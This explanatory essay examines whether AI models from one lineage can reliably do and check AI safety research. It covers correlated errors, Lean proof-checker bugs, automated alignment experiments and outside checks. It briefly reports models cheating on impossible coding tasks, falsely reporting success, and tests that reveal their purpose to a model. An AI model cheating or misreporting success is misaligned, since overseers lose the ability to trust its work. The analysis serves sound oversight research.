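People have made bad judgements of this kind for decades at a time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They corrected the mistake because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument is strongest for models that could do irreversible harm, and they concede that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so developers can still learn from their mistakes.

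Most of the reasons given for expecting errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research apply regardless of lineage. Agents may produce more work than people can review carefully, make mistakes that no person would think to look for, or rely on arguments that no person can follow. Training also rewards work that people approve of, whether or not it is right. A laboratory using five model families would have these problems too, but using only one also makes errors more likely to be correlated across its papers.

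### Ten papers and one assumption

To show why this matters, Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Their example has no numbers, but some are easy to add.

Suppose each paper reports a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45. A pass is twice as likely if the model is safe, so ten independent passes favour safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Someone who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

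Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false in a way that makes all ten papers report a pass whatever the model is like. The chance of ten passes is then

- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.414 if the model is safe, and
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ = 0.100 if it is unsafe.

The ratio is only about 4 to 1. Even a small chance of a shared false assumption removes most of the apparent evidence.

| Chance that every paper passes regardless | Ratio in favour of safety | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from even odds |
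|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 261 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 34 to 1 | 3% |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 20% |

More papers of the same kind don't help. If an eleventh paper that relies on the theory also reports a pass, the ratio falls slightly, to 3.8 to 1, and after 20 passes it is about 2 to 1. A safe model should fail one test in ten, so a long unbroken run of passes increasingly suggests that the theory is false. However many papers report passes, the ratio can never exceed one divided by the chance of a shared failure, which is 10 to 1 here. If the eleventh paper reports a pass without relying on the theory, the ratio doubles to about 8 to 1.

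One failure among the ten would be reassuring, because it would show that the theory wasn't making everything pass. The ratio would rise to about 93 to 1. This depends on the example's all-or-nothing assumption, since a real flaw might affect only nine of the ten papers.

The ten-paper example doesn't show how much of the danger comes from lineage. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of correlated uncertainty: agents share weights, data and training; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share assumptions and methods. The theory in the example is a shared assumption. If most people in the field believed it, a model from another company might well accept it too, and replacing half the agents with that model would change little.

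Measuring how often pairs of papers are wrong together can also miss the problem. Suppose three papers are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, instead of the expected eighth. Correlations can also change suddenly. If ten papers all assume that a model can't influence its own training, they may all become unreliable when a new generation of models learns how.

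A company could try to avoid the problem by having an agent pick out the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust that agent's judgement. Safety engineers sometimes use networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help. But these networks can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

### Whether a checker has to be different

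When a researcher and a checker judge the same evidence, it is almost true by definition that the checker can't catch errors they share. This premise is weaker when the checker can gather new evidence, because even a copy of the researcher may find a mistake by rerunning an experiment.

A checker that differs from the agent it checks can also miss mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and so might not think to look for it. Another AI model might notice it sooner because it would respond to the same clue. A related model could therefore be better than a person at catching mistakes peculiar to AI models, although nobody seems to have tested this.

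A checker must also be able to act on what it finds, which the whistleblowers in DeepMind's experiment could not.

### What relatives share and what training adds

The argument assumes that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. The evidence for this is strong for copies of one model but much weaker for different models from the same company. No one has tested the assumption on a model and its direct successor, which is the most important case for the argument.

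The experiments on inherited traits and self-preference support the claim that training and grading within a model family weaken oversight. But most of them used planted traits or small student models, so they don't show how strong the effects are in a commercial model.

In a newer experiment that comes closer to real practice, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, while the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. One Claude model can therefore do a useful part of aligning a stronger one. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, which probably left less room for inherited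 traits than text that Sonnet had written freely.

Training on a grader's scores can raise the proportion of errors that the grader misses, even if the grader is not biased towards any model. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and its grader recognises 80 of them. Training removes nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the rest. The model now makes 28 errors, far fewer than before, but the grader recognises only eight of them. If a related model with the same blind spots then checks the finished work, it catches 29% of the errors, down from 80% before training. A final checker with different blind spots is therefore more useful after training than before, so a company has reason to keep one out of training.

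The same thing happens when people do the grading. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mostly the errors that people are least likely to notice.

### What a proof checker can settle

The premise that no outside check makes up for the loss is false for some crisp tasks, and mathematics is the clearest case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, software checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, and its verdict doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof or how convincing the proof looks.

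The length of the proof doesn't matter much either. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, far more than any person could check by reading.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October shows both the value and the limits of such checks. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Three apparent results therefore failed together, like the ten papers that share a theory.

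Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A faithful Lean translation of the faulty argument would not have passed.

Even where there is Lean code, someone has to check that it proves the right theorem. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would notice this at once, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library to state a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark theorem in algebra. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully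 checked the most intricate of these definitions.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main result. OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, and its code proves a corollary. A reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily think Lean had confirmed the main result.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but it doesn't show that the accompanying prose is correct.

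In each case the checker determines whether the proof is valid, but a person or a model still has to judge whether it proves what they wanted to know. Safety research involves more of this judgment. A formal proof might show that a program meets its specification, but not that a model which meets the specification is safe.

### Proof checkers have relatives too

Proof checkers are programs and can share bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but both Lean's official checker and a separately written one called nanoda accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a main checker missed.

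Two days later, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), gave a more encouraging account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He explains that the official checker and nanoda had unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's had already been fixed in a newer version than the one that accepted the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had adapted the affected code from the official checker. An AI system from OpenAI then helped find several more bugs in the official checker, and nanoda caught all of them.

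This is a small but unusually clear test of the argument about lineage. The checker with copied code had the same mistake as the original, while the separately written one had a different mistake and was useful against mistakes found later. Unrelated gaps could still overlap, so independence reduced the risk without removing it.

Lean users now have many more checkers to choose from. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) cites a public comparison site that lists 36. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision and also proved that it is consistent. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

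A model family can therefore provide an outside check without anyone having to rely on its judgement. The official Lean checker verified Claude's proof about con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that bugs in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. Each step addresses a known source of error, and such sources are much easier to identify in a proof checker than in a safety assessment.

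### Automated researchers and fixed benchmarks

Much safety research cannot be checked by proof, but it may be possible to score it with a fixed test. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported the strongest results so far for automated safety research of this kind. For each of the ten faults, their teams of Claude agents tried to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Most of these were public, but the agents did not see the test questions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

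Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, and took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people cost $150 an hour. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

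The study is good evidence that one model family can do useful safety research, but it is less informative about oversight. Claude models wrote the literature survey, proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the final behavioural audits. The benchmarks are the main evidence from outside the family, and some of them also use an AI judge. Gains on benchmarks with fixed scoring rules are therefore stronger evidence than the same gains in the audits.

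When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. A second benchmark with different questions and scoring seems to provide a check on tasks that are easy to score, as a second model family might on tasks that are hard to score.

Even fixed tests need someone to interpret them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a clear loss on general tests, to guard against making a model safer but less capable. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but no single drop was large enough to count as a clear loss. If the methods had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of ten independent falls would be one in 1,024. The ten results weren't independent, because they used the same 200 prompts and several used the same model, but the pattern is still hard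 to dismiss as chance. Chen and colleagues report it and say that their check can only rule out a collapse in ability.

They also agree with Bowkis and colleagues that such methods stop working when nobody has learned to measure a fault, because agents then have no score to improve. The most important fault may be a new or rare one.

### Human researchers make shared errors too

A defender of single-lineage research could reply that human scientists have never been independent. They attend the same universities, read the same papers and compete for the same grants. If people's errors on some hard question had a correlation of 0.5, a hundred of them would count as only about two independent reasoners. In Chen and colleagues' study, the human ideas were no more original than the agents'. An AI judge of novelty gave the human ideas 36 points for one fault and 41 for another, compared with 39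 and 42 for the agents' usual winning methods.

The reply is right that a human laboratory is a poor standard of independence, but it is less convincing as a defence of replacing people. Two independent reasoners are still better than one, and a mixed group of people and models could be better than either alone if they tend to make different mistakes. Automation also adds the model family's shared errors to the human biases, which remain because people still choose the problems and approve the results, and because models learn from human writing and ratings.

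### When a related checker is the better one

The most practical objection is that a related checker may be more capable than any available alternative. Suppose a checker can't see half of the researcher's errors because the two are related, but misses only 10% of the rest. It misses

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%

of all errors. An outsider without the blind spot is a better replacement only if it misses fewer than 55% of this researcher's errors. If the blind spot covered only a tenth of the errors, the related checker would miss 19%, and a much weaker outsider would be a bad substitute. A laboratory that already has the best model in the world might reasonably keep it as its main checker.

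If the laboratory can afford both checkers, even a weak outsider may be worth adding. An outsider that misses 70% of errors, independently of the first checker, reduces the missed errors from 55% to 38.5%. Another relative with the same blind spot could not reduce them below 50%, so in this example the outsider is the better addition even if it misses 90% of errors. However, a weak outsider might raise many false alarms, and the benefit shrinks if it tends to miss the same subtle errors as the first checker.

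A checker from outside the lineage can also help estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked animals in a second. Similarly, if two checkers find x and y errors, and z of these are the same, the estimated total is xy/z. Suppose there are 100 errors, and two checkers from the same lineage can detect only the same 50. If each finds 45, they share about 40.5 on average, so the estimate is 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50, which omits the 50 errors neither can detect. An independent outsider that finds 60 of the 100 would share about 27 with one of them, which gives 45 × 60 / 27 = 100.

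Both calculations require someone to check which reported errors are real. This is fairly easy for code but difficult for judgements about what an experiment shows.

### What each outside check leaves shared

An outside check is useful to the extent that it doesn't share what the researcher and the existing checkers have in common. Every available check shares some of it.

| Check | What it changes | What may still be shared |
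|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or fixed test | Who decides whether the work passes | The choice of statement or test |
| Another model family | Weights and the developer's own training | Public text, training for approval, the evidence supplied |
| Outside evaluators | Staff, incentives and some methods | The developer's evidence, the field's theories, AI tools |
| Human review | The kind of reasoner | Human biases, summaries written by models |

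Using another model family would remove the errors that come from one company's weights and any trait that passes only between closely related models, but not the faults that similar training produces in every family. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, but in both cases a model presented failure as success. A company that asked one of these models to check the other's reports would still have reason to look at the test results itself.

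Outside evaluators have different employers and may ask questions that nobody at the developer considered. How much this helps depends on their access. If they read only the developer's report, they are like Dietrich and List's jurors, who can't do better than their evidence allows. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was partly of this kind. Evaluators who run their own experiments can add evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's choices, as Andon Labs did with its simulated business. But they may still analyse the results with the developer's models, or rely on the theory that everyone in the field believes. In the ten-paper example, an outside team that tested the theory itself would contribute more than one that replicated all ten papers.

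Human reviewers don't share any weights with the models, but training may have taught those models to make the mistakes that people overlook. Reviewers also depend on models to decide what they see. At Anthropic, an automated ranking picks the few flagged transcripts that a person reads. Even careful reviewers will rarely discover a blind spot in the ranking, because they read only what it selects. Reading a few randomly chosen transcripts would find fewer problems per hour, but it could reveal some that the ranking would have missed.
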